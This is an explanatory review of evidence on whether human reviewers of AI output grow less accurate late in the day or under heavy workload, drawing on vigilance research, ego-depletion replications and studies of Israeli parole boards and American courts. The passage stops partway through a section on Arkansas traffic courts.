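# Does human review of AI output get worse late in the day or under a heavy workload?

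## How a decline in review quality would show, and what can imitate it

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system produces before it takes effect or soon afterwards. For example, a software engineer approves or refuses the commands a coding agent proposes, a lawyer corrects a draft written by a language model, or a radiologist confirms or overturns a classifier's label on a scan. The system does most of the work, and the reviewer is useful for catching the minority of items that are wrong.

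Organisations tend to count human review as equally strong at all hours. If reviewers catch fewer faults at five in the afternoon than at ten in the morning, the protection an item gets depends on when it arrives. Managers who could predict such a decline could move breaks, send risky items to fresh reviewers or recheck the late ones. But if they acted on a decline that wasn't real, they would spend money on these measures at the wrong hours.

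Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, can affect even a well-rested reviewer on the first item of the day. Fatigue may make it worse, since accepting usually takes the least effort, but changing the schedule will not fix the problem if a reviewer approves nearly everything throughout the day.

### Time of day, time on task and workload

"Late in the day" can refer to three things. Time of day is the hour. Time on task is how long a reviewer has been working without a break, whatever the hour. Workload is how many items the reviewer must judge in a given time, and how demanding they are. In an ordinary office the three rise together. By four in the afternoon, someone who started at nine has worked a long stretch and often has a long queue. A night reviewer who starts at 4 a.m. with an empty inbox is working at a late hour, but without the long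 stretch of work or the backlog.

Time of day affects alertness through the body's daily rhythm, which has a cycle of about 24 hours. In people who sleep at night, alertness is lowest in the hours before dawn, rises through the morning and often dips in the early afternoon before recovering. This rhythm would not produce a steady decline from nine to five, but it is a much stronger reason to worry about night shifts.

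The classic evidence on time on task comes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth. In 1943 he was commissioned to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He built a laboratory version of the job, in which a pointer moved round a blank dial in small regular steps and occasionally made a double step. Volunteers watched it for up to two hours and reported the double steps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement.

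Mackworth also tested ways to restore performance. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field by Klein and Feltmate (2025), reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on results reduced or eliminated the decline, while urging people to pay special attention had no effect. A later experimenter interrupted a similar watch for 30 seconds every five minutes and found a much smaller decline. The decline can also start well before half an hour. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) describe a task in which people watch a stream of images for the few that stay on screen slightly too long, and their performance starts to decline within three minutes.

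How much of this applies to AI review depends on the task. The double step in Mackworth's clock test lasted only an instant, while a draft contract stays on the screen until somebody deals with it. Donald Broadbent, one of the field's main theorists, concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when signals remain present. Watching an agent's actions scroll past is much closer to the clock test than reading a document at one's own pace is.

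A heavy workload can make reviews worse even when reviewers aren't tired. A reviewer with one minute for an item that needs four will skip checks, even at nine in the morning. The three causes should therefore produce different patterns. An effect of the daily rhythm should appear at the same hour whenever the shift began, an effect of time on task should shrink after a break, and an effect of workload should rise and fall with the length of the queue and disappear when the queue is cleared.

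### Missing more, or flagging less

Measuring a reviewer's performance requires both the catch rate, which is the share of faulty items the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound items the reviewer wrongly flags. The catch rate alone is misleading because a reviewer can reach 100% by flagging everything.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists took up in the 1950s and 1960s, turns these two rates into two further quantities. The theory assumes that each item gives the reviewer some amount of suspicion. Faulty items give more on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the groups, that is, how well the reviewer tells faulty items from sound ones. Threshold is how much suspicion the reviewer needs before flagging. With bell-shaped groups of equal spread, sensitivity is

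d' = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.842 and z(5%) is −1.645.

Suppose a reviewer starts a session by catching 80% of faulty items and wrongly flagging 5% of sound ones. Sensitivity is z(80%) − z(5%), which is 0.842 + 1.645, or about 2.49. Some hours later, the same reviewer catches about 67% and wrongly flags 2%. Sensitivity is now z(66.7%) − z(2%), which is 0.432 + 2.054, again about 2.49. The reviewer tells faulty items from sound ones as well as before but is less willing to flag them, and the resulting 13-point drop in the catch rate could be mistaken for an effect of fatigue. The table compares this reviewer with one whose catch rate falls just as far through a real loss of sensitivity, for a batch of 1,000 outputs of which 100 are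 faulty.

| | Start of session | Later, higher threshold | Later, lower sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs caught, of 100 | 80 | 67 | 67 |
| Sound outputs flagged, of 900 | 45 | 18 | 99 |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 2% | 11% |
| d' | 2.49 | 2.49 | 1.67 |

Thirteen more faults get through in each of the two later columns, so a higher threshold also does harm. A manager can lower the threshold by changing the instructions or the penalty for a needless flag, while restoring sensitivity takes rest, more time per item or an easier task.

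Researchers have disagreed for sixty years about which of the two changes causes the vigilance decrement. In 1963 Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that their watchers had become stricter about what to report but had not lost sensitivity. In the same year Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reported a real loss of sensitivity. Raja Parasuraman later tried to reconcile these findings by proposing that sensitivity falls when items come fast and the watcher must compare each one with a standard held in memory, while the threshold for reporting rises in almost all tasks. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found lost sensitivity in most of them, across many kinds of task.

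That looked close to decisive until critics examined the false alarms. Watchers in these experiments make very few, so the rate has little room to fall. When watchers raise their threshold, they catch fewer targets but their false alarm rate stays the same, and the formula shows a loss of sensitivity that never happened. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which David Thomson and colleagues demonstrated this. Volunteers looked for the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. For one group, the stream included the names of other animals, which drew more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when it was calculated over the whole stream, but when the analysis covered only the targets and the other animals, only the threshold changed. Klein and Feltmate accept the warning but think it goes too far to dismiss every reported loss of sensitivity, and they point out that Thomson's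 team left out much of the older literature.

The same artefact can affect studies of human review of AI output. If a reviewer almost never flags a sound output, the false alarm rate is at or near zero, and z(0) has no finite value.

Besides losing sensitivity or adopting a stricter threshold, a reviewer may stop looking for a while. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading catches no errors and raises no false alarms, which in the totals resembles a mixture of the other two. One research team separated the three by varying how obvious the signals were, since an attentive person with a strict threshold still reports an obvious one. When other researchers applied that method to a large existing data set, they found evidence of lapses instead of the apparent loss of sensitivity. The equivalent test for someone reviewing AI output would be to include a blatant error among the subtle ones,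 because a reviewer who approves it was probably not reading.

A reviewer's threshold for flagging can also rise without fatigue. People often begin a watch expecting more signals than there are, and report fewer as they learn the true frequency. An analysis of 30 published experiments, which Klein and Feltmate review, found strong support for this as a major part of the decline. A new reviewer who flags many outputs in the first hour and then learns that the AI system is mostly right would show the same pattern, and some of that adjustment is sensible.

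### Decision fatigue and mental depletion

Decision fatigue is the hypothesis that making many decisions makes later ones less careful or closer to a default. It is separate from the vigilance decrement, which concerns watching. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. The reasoning is that hard decisions take mental effort, which becomes unpleasant when prolonged, so people gather less information about each case and rely more on what they already believed. Someone checking an AI system that is right nineteen times in twenty already expects the next output to be fine, so the hypothesis predicts that they will become more likely to approve outputs as they make more decisions.

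Much of the idea's early appeal came from a theory about willpower. Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed in 1998 that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. They called the resulting state ego depletion, or in plainer terms, mental depletion. In the standard experiment, one group does a task that demands self-control while another does an easy version, and researchers then compare the groups on a second task. They report the difference between the group averages in standard deviations, as d (unrelated to d'). Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, put the average d in published studies at a substantial 0.62. They noted that another team's correction for bias towards small, successful studies had brought it close to zero.

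In *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016), 23 laboratories ran the same procedure on 2,141 people. They found an effect of d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. An effect of that size means that the average person in the depleted group does worse than about 52% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

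Defenders of the theory blamed the task. Volunteers pressed a key depending on whether a word on the screen contained an "e" that was not next to another vowel. In the original paper-and-pencil version, volunteers first crossed out every "e" until it became a habit, then had to resist the habit. Baumeister and Vohs (2016), in *Misguided Effort With Elusive Implications*, argued that without the habit there was nothing to resist, and noted that the volunteers reported frustration but no fatigue. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, made a similar objection. The objection is reasonable, though Baumeister had passed the procedure on to the organisers and agreed to its use. Baumeister and Vohs conceded that the burden of proof had shifted to them and promised a large test with procedures they trusted.

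Two large tests followed. Dang, Barker and colleagues (2020), in *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, used different tasks in 12 laboratories with 1,775 people. They found a small but statistically significant effect (d = 0.10), which rose to 0.16 after they dropped participants who might have been answering at random. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) ran the promised test in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*. They had specialists nominate the tasks, trained 36 laboratories by video and tested 3,531 people. The effect was not significant (d = 0.06), and they calculated that the data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was a modest one. Rules set in advance excluded 30% of participants from that analysis. With everyone included, d was 0.08 and significant.

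Englert and Bertrams (2021) replied in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* that even this test settled nothing. They may be right about the theory, but the difference between 0.06 and 0.08 doesn't matter for planning a review rota, because both effects are too small to justify changing the schedule.

Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) got a different result with a much longer first task in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*. People spent 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding exercise that required looking away from a flash that naturally draws the eye. They then did a second task that required them to withhold a key press. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35, with almost no variation between samples. At that size, the average tired participant does worse than about 63% of the rested ones.

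Baumeister took this as vindication. A 2024 review from the same camp, *Self-control and limited willpower*, had already described the effect's replicability as well established, and in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* Baumeister now counts two of the multi-laboratory tests as complete successes. One of the two appears to be the test that found 0.10, and calling that a complete success is generous. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht finds the 2025 result just as convincing, but argues in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* that half an hour of hard effort produces ordinary mental fatigue, which researchers have studied for over a century. Inzlicht adds that the new result does nothing to restore confidence in the hundreds of experiments built on a few minutes of effort.

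The evidence favors Inzlicht. The original claim, that a brief act of self-control impairs the next one, has failed its two biggest tests. The evidence still supports the less surprising claim that sustained hard work makes people somewhat worse at what comes next. Both sides agree that tired people can often still perform if they have a strong enough reason to. The experiments make a decline among reviewers plausible, but they don't show how large it would be, because none asked anyone to judge a document or ran for a working day.

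### What can imitate a decline

Laboratory studies cannot establish how large the effect is, so most of the evidence has to come from records of real work, such as rulings, prescriptions, inspection reports and approval logs. These records can show a decline even when no reviewer has got worse.

The most common reason review quality seems to decline when it hasn't is a change in case mix, the kinds of items that arrive at a given time. Patients who call a medical advice line at night differ from those who call at noon. Andersson and colleagues found this problem serious enough in their pilot data that they abandoned comparisons between hours of the day. AI output can shift in the same way. If customers send simple questions in the morning and disputes in the evening, a reviewer may miss more faults in the evening because those faults are harder to spot.

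Workers also choose what to do before a break. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) responded to a well-known study of Israeli parole boards by simulating a judge who never tires or makes errors but avoids starting a long case when little time remains. The simulation assumed that favourable rulings take longer on average, as they did in the real data. With five minutes left in the simulated session, 12% of the favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. The held-over cases opened the next session, so favourable rulings became less common towards each break and more common again after it, without any fatigue. Reviewers who leave complicated items until after lunch will produce the same pattern.

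Measuring the catch rate by position in the queue also distorts the result, because only fast reviewers reach the later positions. Suppose one reviewer spends a minute on each item and catches 60% of faults, while another spends four minutes and catches 85%. In a four-hour shift, the first reviews 240 items and the second reviews 60. Their pooled catch rate is 72.5% over the first 60 positions and 60% after that, so reviewers appear to get worse after their sixtieth item even though neither one's catch rate changed.

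Many records measure only leniency, such as how often a judge granted a request or a reviewer clicked "approve". If approvals rise from 90% to 95% in the evening, the reviewers may be checking less carefully, the evening's outputs may be better, or the morning's reviewers may have been too strict. We can't tell which from the approval rate alone, because it doesn't show which decisions were right. Researchers can also interpret different changes as signs of fatigue. They have done so when judges refused more requests, doctors prescribed more and nurses rated cases as more urgent. Andersson and colleagues complain that the direction of the effect is seldom obvious beforehand and easy to explain afterwards. They recommend preregistration, in which researchers commit to a prediction and an analysis before they see the results.

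Better study designs remove the other problems. Random order keeps the case mix from differing systematically between early and late reviews, provided that reviewers cannot skip or postpone items. Courts and clinics can rarely randomize the order, but software that assigns AI outputs for review can do so easily. Comparing each reviewer's late items with their own early ones, over shifts of similar length, prevents fast workers from dominating the later positions.

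Overlapping shifts separate the effect of time of day from the effect of hours worked, which random case order alone does not do. At two in the afternoon, one person may be in the seventh hour of work and a colleague in the first, while both receive cases from the same stream. Andersson and colleagues used this comparison with nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line. The person who started earlier probably also got up earlier, so the design works best when the same people rotate between shifts.

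An organisation can check whether decisions were correct only if it already knows the right answer for some items. It can plant known faults among the real items and measure the catch rate at any hour or stage of a shift. Planted errors don't give a false alarm rate, so someone also has to check a sample of what the reviewer flagged and estimate how many sound items passed through the queue. Without that rate, a tired reviewer looks the same as one who is merely stricter. The planted errors must also resemble real faults and be few in number. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, so a queue with many planted errors would overstate how well reviewers catch real faults.

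## Israeli parole boards and the effect of meal breaks

The best-known evidence that decisions change between breaks comes from parole hearings in Israel. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) reported in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end. After the judges stopped to eat, the rate returned to about 65%. The finding is known as the "hungry judge" effect, and researchers have argued about it since.

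### The 2011 study

The data covered 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges sat on two parole boards that handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests. A criminologist and a social worker advised them. Parole itself was the subject of 78% of the rulings, and the rest were on smaller requests, such as removing a tracking device or moving to another prison. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each.

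A late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions. The judge chose when to take each break, on average after about eight cases in the first session and eleven in the second. Overall, the judges turned down 64% of requests. Nearly half of these refusals were postponements, typically for about a month. The researchers counted them as refusals because the prisoner's situation stayed the same in the meantime.

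Danziger and colleagues then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a favourable ruling while the others stay fixed. They controlled for the severity of the crime, months served, previous imprisonments, whether a rehabilitation programme was available, the prisoner's sex and ethnicity, and each judge's general leniency. Cases near the start of a session still tended to do better. The researchers also considered whether judges became strict once they had used up a daily quota of favourable rulings. If so, a favourable ruling would be less likely after many earlier ones, but they found that it was more likely.

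They suggested that repeated rulings tired the judges, who then chose the easier option of leaving things as they were. Refusing did seem easier, since unfavourable rulings took 5.21 minutes on average, compared with 7.37 for favourable ones, and the written verdicts averaged 47 words, compared with 90. When the regression included both the number of cases decided and the minutes since the break, only the number of cases predicted the outcome. That fits decision fatigue better than an effect of time on task, but the two measures are so closely correlated (0.72) that their effects are hard to separate.

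The paper acknowledges that it had no measure of the judges' mental state or mood, and that it could not tell whether rest or food made the difference because every break was a meal. Its supporting material also shows that the size of the drop depends on how many cases are plotted. The famous graph plots the first 95% of cases in each session and shows a drop of 65 percentage points. With only the first 80%, the drop would be about 45 points. Few sessions ran long, so the near-zero rates at the end come from a small number of cases.

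### Whether the order of cases was random

A decline within sessions is evidence of a change in the judges only if the cases at the end were as strong as the cases at the start. Danziger and colleagues argued that they were, because a case's place depended almost entirely on when the prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the judge knew nothing about the next case when deciding to take a break. The characteristics they could measure, such as previous imprisonments, hardly varied with position in the session.

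Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed this in the same journal later that year, after interviewing people involved in the hearings and analysing the original data together with their own. They found that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last (Chatziathanasiou, 2022, *Beware the Lure of Narratives*). These prisoners made up about a third of cases and won 15% of the time, against 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their strongest cases first.

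On these figures, legal representation could explain only part of the decline. Even if every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and none at the end did, the success rate would fall by 20 points, from 35% to 15%. If lawyers also put their best cases first, the drop would be larger by an unknown amount.

The original authors replied that case order and meal breaks still predicted the rulings after they added legal representation to their regressions, so missing lawyers did not fully explain the effect. But they did not report how much smaller the effect became, as both Glöckner and Chatziathanasiou point out. The original authors also denied that the prison of origin determined the order of cases, but they could check this for only five of the 50 days.

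### A judge who avoids long cases before a break

Glöckner simulated a judge who never tires but avoids starting long cases near a break. The simulation used 10,000 cases in random order, and 36% of them deserved a favourable ruling, as in the real data. Favourable cases took 7.37 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.21, each with a standard deviation of two minutes. If a case would have pushed the session past 60 minutes, the judge left it for the next session.

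With five minutes left, 12% of favourable cases and 46% of unfavourable ones still fit. Out of every 100 cases that might come next, 36 are favourable and about 4 of those fit, while 64 are unfavourable and about 29 of those fit. The favourable share of the cases the judge can still start is therefore

(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%

The same calculation for other amounts of remaining time shows how quickly the share falls near the break.

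| Minutes left | Favourable cases that fit | Unfavourable cases that fit | Favourable share of cases that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 34% |
| 7 | 43% | 81% | 23% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 6% |

Cases late in a session tend to have less time left, so the favourable rate falls with position.

How far the favourable share falls depends on how much the decision times vary. The real times had a standard deviation of about five minutes, compared with two in the simulation, so long and short cases overlapped more. Glöckner also ran a version with a skewed distribution, which is closer to how decision times usually look, and reported similar conclusions. But with those settings, 38% of favourable cases and 55% of unfavourable ones take five minutes or less, and the favourable share falls only to 28%. Careful scheduling would still produce a decline in that version,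 but a much gentler one than the 2011 graph shows.

The simulation also failed to match the start of the sessions, where its favourable rate was about 45% and the real rate was about 65%. The real rate was high even in the first session of the day, which is difficult to explain by cases left over from before a break, since boards probably rarely held cases over to another day.

A bigger difficulty is that the judge has to know roughly how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues said that judges had no details in advance. Glöckner replied that a rough guess would be enough, and that a judge or clerk might base one on the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer. Glöckner also simulated a judge who has no such clues and stops after a case has run over the limit. This rule alone produced no decline.

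A decline of roughly 15 percentage points reappeared when the analysis left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as in the 2011 graph, and when each ruling slightly resembled the one before. Favourable rulings tend to take longer, so they are more likely to run over the limit, and cutting off the end of the session removes too many of them. Glöckner concluded that time management could account for a drop of between 15 and 45 points, depending on how much judges could foresee, and accepted that something else must have contributed to the rest.

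### New rulings from the same boards

Two of the original authors later helped collect a new set of rulings from the same setting. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analysed 804 decisions on new parole requests from 82 days in 2005, 2006 and 2008. It excluded postponements and kept the cases at the end of each session. The share of prisoners released fell from about 60% to about 30% across the range of positions. With controls, each later position lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points, so a prisoner in tenth place was about 12 points less likely to get parole than one in first place, a far smaller difference than the 2011 paper reported.

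The new data support one of Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's points, that prisoners who appeared later were less likely to have a lawyer. The share with a lawyer was 17 percentage points higher in the first three cases of a session than in the rest. Prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole, other things being equal. Multiplying the two gives a gap of about 3 points in the parole rate, which is too small to explain the decline. When Meier and colleagues reweighted the cases so that early and late prisoners were equally likely to have a lawyer, their main results held.

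Meier and colleagues also tested Glöckner's explanation that judges put off long cases until after a break. If so, cases at the start of a session should last longer than cases at the end. They found no such difference, but their margin of error was wide enough to allow a fall of more than two minutes between the first case and the tenth. In a more convincing test, they removed the last five minutes of every session, when avoiding long cases should affect the results most. The decline stayed about the same size. It shrank but did not vanish when they removed the first three or the last three cases.

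This evidence does not prove that the order of cases was random. According to the 2011 paper, a case's position depended on when the prisoner's lawyer arrived, but about 60% of the prisoners in the new data had no lawyer. Meier and colleagues report that, according to officials, the prison service set the order at random, although late vans and lawyers sometimes disrupted it. They found that prisoners' criminal records, sentences and behaviour in prison differed little by position. They calculated that unrecorded differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to account for the whole effect.

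Their main result still gives some reason to suspect unrecorded differences between earlier and later prisoners. To test whether early release affects reoffending, they treated a prisoner's position in the session as a matter of luck that changed the chance of parole. Prisoners who appeared later were more likely to return to prison, so they concluded that parole reduces reoffending. Taken literally, their estimate means that parole cuts a borderline prisoner's chance of returning by 64 percentage points, although only 42% of all the prisoners in the sample returned. The estimate is imprecise, and borderline prisoners may benefit unusually from release. But if the later prisoners were worse risks in ways the files did not record, they would have been refused parole more often and reoffended more often even if the judges were not tired.

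### Whether the effect is too large to be real

In a 2017 blog post, the psychologist Daniel Lakens argued that readers should dismiss the 2011 finding because no psychological cause could be so powerful. The argument starts from Glöckner's conversion of the drop into a standardised difference, d. A fall from 65% to 5% means that the odds of a favourable ruling go from 1.86 to 0.053, a ratio of about 35. The usual conversion is

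d = ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π

which gives 1.96. Lakens compares this with the difference in height between young Dutch men and women, which is about 13 centimetres and also has a d of about 2. If hunger affected people's minds that strongly, everyone would already know. Schools would not teach before lunch, and surgeons would not operate. In a large review of psychological research, Lakens found that effects near this size were almost true by definition, such as the finding that leaders have charisma.

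This is a good argument against hunger or mental depletion as the sole cause. The depletion experiment in 23 laboratories found a d of only 0.04, and the 2025 experiments by Dang and colleagues, with at least half an hour of hard effort, found no more than 0.35. It is a weaker argument against the decline itself, because lawyers, scheduling and the choice of which cases to plot could all have added to the difference, and their effects could be larger than psychological ones.

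The figure of 2 also depends on comparing the first cases with the last. The original authors report a drop from 65% to 20% for 80% of cases, which gives a d of 1.1. The decline from 60% to 30% in the newer rulings gives 0.7. The 12-point difference between the first and tenth positions gives less than 0.3, an effect too small to cause widespread disruption in society before lunch.

Comparing a d from court rulings with one from laboratory tasks is also not straightforward, because a ruling is a yes-or-no decision and d here measures the change in a judge's threshold against the variation between cases. If most requests are close to the threshold, a slightly stricter judge will refuse many more of them. The judges were most lenient after lunch, but nobody measured how alert they were or how well they decided. This weakens Lakens's further point that people are usually sluggish then, when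 the judges seemed to be at their best.

### Whether granting parole wears judges out

Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019) tested the proposed explanation directly in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, using the original data, which Levav shared with them. They reproduced the decline within sessions and the recovery after breaks, then identified an overlooked prediction of the explanation. If granting a request takes more mental effort than refusing it, a judge who has just granted several should be more tired than one who has refused several, and so less likely to grant the next.

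They found the reverse. In their main regression, each further case in the session cut the odds of a favourable ruling by about a third, while each earlier grant raised them by about 43%. These effects nearly cancelled out after a grant, leaving the next prisoner's odds almost unchanged, while a refusal lowered them by about a third. The original paper had reported the same tendency when it ruled out a quota, but its authors had not noticed that the tendency conflicted with their own explanation.

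Differences between judges could create some of this pattern artificially. If some judges become stricter quickly and others hardly at all, a record of many grants is partly a sign that the judge is one who changes less. When Daljord and colleagues allowed strictness to change differently for each judge, the average influence of past grants fell by about half. It remained clearly positive for two of the eight judges, and only one judge fitted all the predictions of the depletion theory. Six judges showed a decline and recovery, while two showed no clear pattern. Most of these individual results are uncertain because there were so few rulings for each judge.

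Similar rulings could also come in runs because similar cases arrived together, for instance when one lawyer had several strong clients. Daljord and colleagues assumed a random order and could not fully test that possibility. Their results count against the idea that granting parole uses up a judge's mental resources. The researchers acknowledge that the results do not rule out ordinary fatigue, but note that a general theory of fatigue could just as easily have explained a rising rate of parole. A tired judge who relies on first impressions might be harsher or more lenient, depending on those impressions.

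### The study in arguments for AI in law

Chatziathanasiou counted more than 1,400 citations of the 2011 paper by October 2021, and traces part of its influence to Daniel Kahneman, who edited it for the journal and later presented it in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Writers on AI in law often cite it in answer to the worry that software for assessing defendants may be biased, because it makes algorithms look better by comparison with judges. The economist Jennifer Doleac, for example, responded that judges are biased too, and that their decisions depend on whether they are hungry.

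Chatziathanasiou objects that this comparison makes human judgment look worse than the evidence warrants. A legislature that handed parole decisions to an algorithm because of this study would take on new risks, including biased predictions and judges who trust them too much, and might not be fixing a real problem. The warning is sensible even if the effect is real, because a court could first try changing the order of cases or the timing of breaks. But Chatziathanasiou goes too far in concluding that there is no hungry judge effect. The critics had shown only that other explanations were possible, and the newer rulings have since shown a smaller decline that holds up against several of their objections.

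The parole research still supports the claim that prisoners who appeared later in a session before these boards were less likely to get a favourable ruling. A difference of 10 to 30 percentage points is more believable than the original estimate of 65, and nobody has established how much of the difference came from the judges. The rise in favourable rulings after meals is not good evidence that breaks restore judgment, because judges chose when to stop and the boards often moved on to another prison's cases afterwards.

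The rulings also don't show whether the judges got worse, because nobody knew which prisoners ought to have been released. The lenient decisions at the start of a session may have contained as many mistakes as the strict ones at the end. For the same reason, the study gives no estimate of how many errors a tired reviewer of AI output would miss. A tired reviewer would probably also shift toward approving rather than refusing, because approval is usually the easy option when checking AI output, whereas the easy option for the judges was to refuse.

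## Arraignment, traffic and criminal courts

The Israeli parole data contained about 1,100 rulings by eight judges, who chose their own break times. *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022) looked for the same pattern in 96,318 decisions by 41 judges in a large American city, where the court set the meal times.

### Release decisions at arraignment

An arraignment is a defendant's first appearance in court after an arrest. If the case continues, the judge either releases the defendant unconditionally until the next hearing or imposes a restriction, usually bail, which is money the defendant pays and loses if they don't return. Judges in this court could consider only whether the defendant was likely to come back. They released 58% of defendants unconditionally. Only about 7% of defendants given bail could pay it at the hearing, so most of them went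 to jail.

In each courtroom, one judge worked from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., with lunch from 1:00 to 2:15, and another worked from 5 p.m. to 1 a.m., with dinner from 9:15 to 10:15. Judges rarely took other breaks. They generally knew nothing about a case before it began. The law required an arraignment within 24 hours of arrest, so the court heard people roughly in order of arrest. Transport, paperwork and the length of earlier hearings also affected the exact time of each hearing. The order was not random, though nobody scheduled serious cases for a particular hour.

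The raw release rate fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 a.m., and by almost 10 points between 5 and 6:30 p.m. The share of felonies, the share of defendants with publicly funded lawyers and the split of cases between the two courtrooms also changed over those hours. A change in the mix of cases can lower the overall release rate even if judges treat each type of case the same way all day. For example, if judges always release 70% of people charged with misdemeanours and 40% of people charged with felonies, the overall rate drops from 64% to 52% when felonies rise from 20% of cases at 9 a.m. to 60% at 11 a.m.

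To remove such differences, Shroff and Vamvourellis estimated what the release rate would have been at each hour if every case in the session had come up then. In the example, with equal numbers of cases at the two hours, the estimated rate is 58% for both. They used two statistical models. One predicted the chance of release from the time of the hearing and the details of the case, including the charge, criminal record, missed court dates, type of lawyer and judge. The other predicted when a case with those details was likely to come up, which let the researchers give more weight to kinds of case that were scarce at a given hour. Statisticians call this method doubly robust because, with enough data, it gives the right answer if either model is correct. It cannot correct for anything missing from the records.

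After this adjustment, the release rate fell by about 6 points between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m., and by about the same amount between 6 and 9:15 p.m. It was flat between lunch and 5 p.m. and between dinner and 1 a.m. Also adjusting for details such as the defendant's job and the prosecutor's identity barely changed these results.

Both declines came in a judge's first session of the shift, one in the morning and the other in the evening, so the body's daily rhythm is an unlikely cause. Time on task is also a poor explanation, because it should have produced a decline after the meals too. The effect was small compared with the differences between judges, whose average release rates for cases with identical recorded characteristics had a standard deviation of almost 10 percentage points.

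### No recovery after lunch

If tiredness caused the decline before lunch and rest cured it, the release rate should have risen by about 6 points after the break. Shroff and Vamvourellis compared the last half hour before lunch with the first half hour after it and found a rise of 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 3. A small recovery is possible, but a full one is unlikely. The cases just before and after lunch looked alike, so this comparison depends much less on statistical adjustment. If the 75-minute break had been too short to help, the release rate should have kept falling through the afternoon, but it did not. Dinner made no significant difference either, though judges seem to have worked through it at times.

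The researchers also tested whether judges relied more on prosecutors' recommendations as a session went on. Prosecutors usually tell the judge what they want, and agreeing is an easy default. In 39,157 cases from 2013 to 2015, judges almost always agreed when prosecutors asked for release, but set bail only 57% of the time when prosecutors asked for it. If decision fatigue made judges defer more, agreement should have risen during a session and fallen after a break. Agreement barely changed during the sessions, and a 2.7-point drop after lunch was not statistically significant. The measure is crude because it counted any amount of bail as agreement, and judges rarely set the exact sum requested. However, a stricter definition gave almost the same result.

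The steady agreement rate also casts some doubt on the 6-point decline. Judges almost never refused a prosecutor's request for release, so they could only have become stricter late in the morning by siding more often with prosecutors who wanted bail. Agreement should then have risen by about 6 points too, unless prosecutors had also started asking for bail more often. They might have done so because they were tired, or because the later cases were worse in ways that weren't recorded. The agreement data cover fewer years and are less precise, so this is only a reason for caution.

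*Tired Judges* (Torres and Williams, 2022), a much smaller study of 284 bail hearings in two New Jersey jurisdictions, found more signs of fatigue. The order of cases and the length of the session affected the amount of bail both judges set, and one judge engaged less as fatigue grew. But Shroff and Vamvourellis note that there was again no evidence that fatigue changed how often judges departed from prosecutors' recommendations.

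### Arkansas traffic courts

*The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior* (Hemrajani and Hobert, 2024) uses data on about 46,400 traffic charges from Pulaski County, Arkansas, in 2019 and 2020. Most drivers paid without a hearing, so only 16,513 charges reached a judge. At arraignment in this court, the driver enters a plea and the judge can dismiss the charge immediately. If the driver pleads not guilty and the judge does not dismiss the charge, it goes to trial. Confirming the charge is the easy choice at arraignment, because judges generally give the police officer's evidence the benefit of the doubt then.

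| | Arraignments | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Charges | about 14,700 | 1,793 |
| Usual length of a hearing | about 1 minute | 1 to 2 hours |
| Charges dismissed overall | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| Change during a session | from about 30% to under 18% | none detected |

The chance of dismissal at arraignment fell by about 3 percentage points an hour, with controls for offence type, judge, plea, number of charges and whether the driver had a lawyer. Hemrajani and Hobert had also predicted that tired judges would impose higher fines, because the standard amount that people pay without a hearing is the easiest to choose, but they found no such increase.

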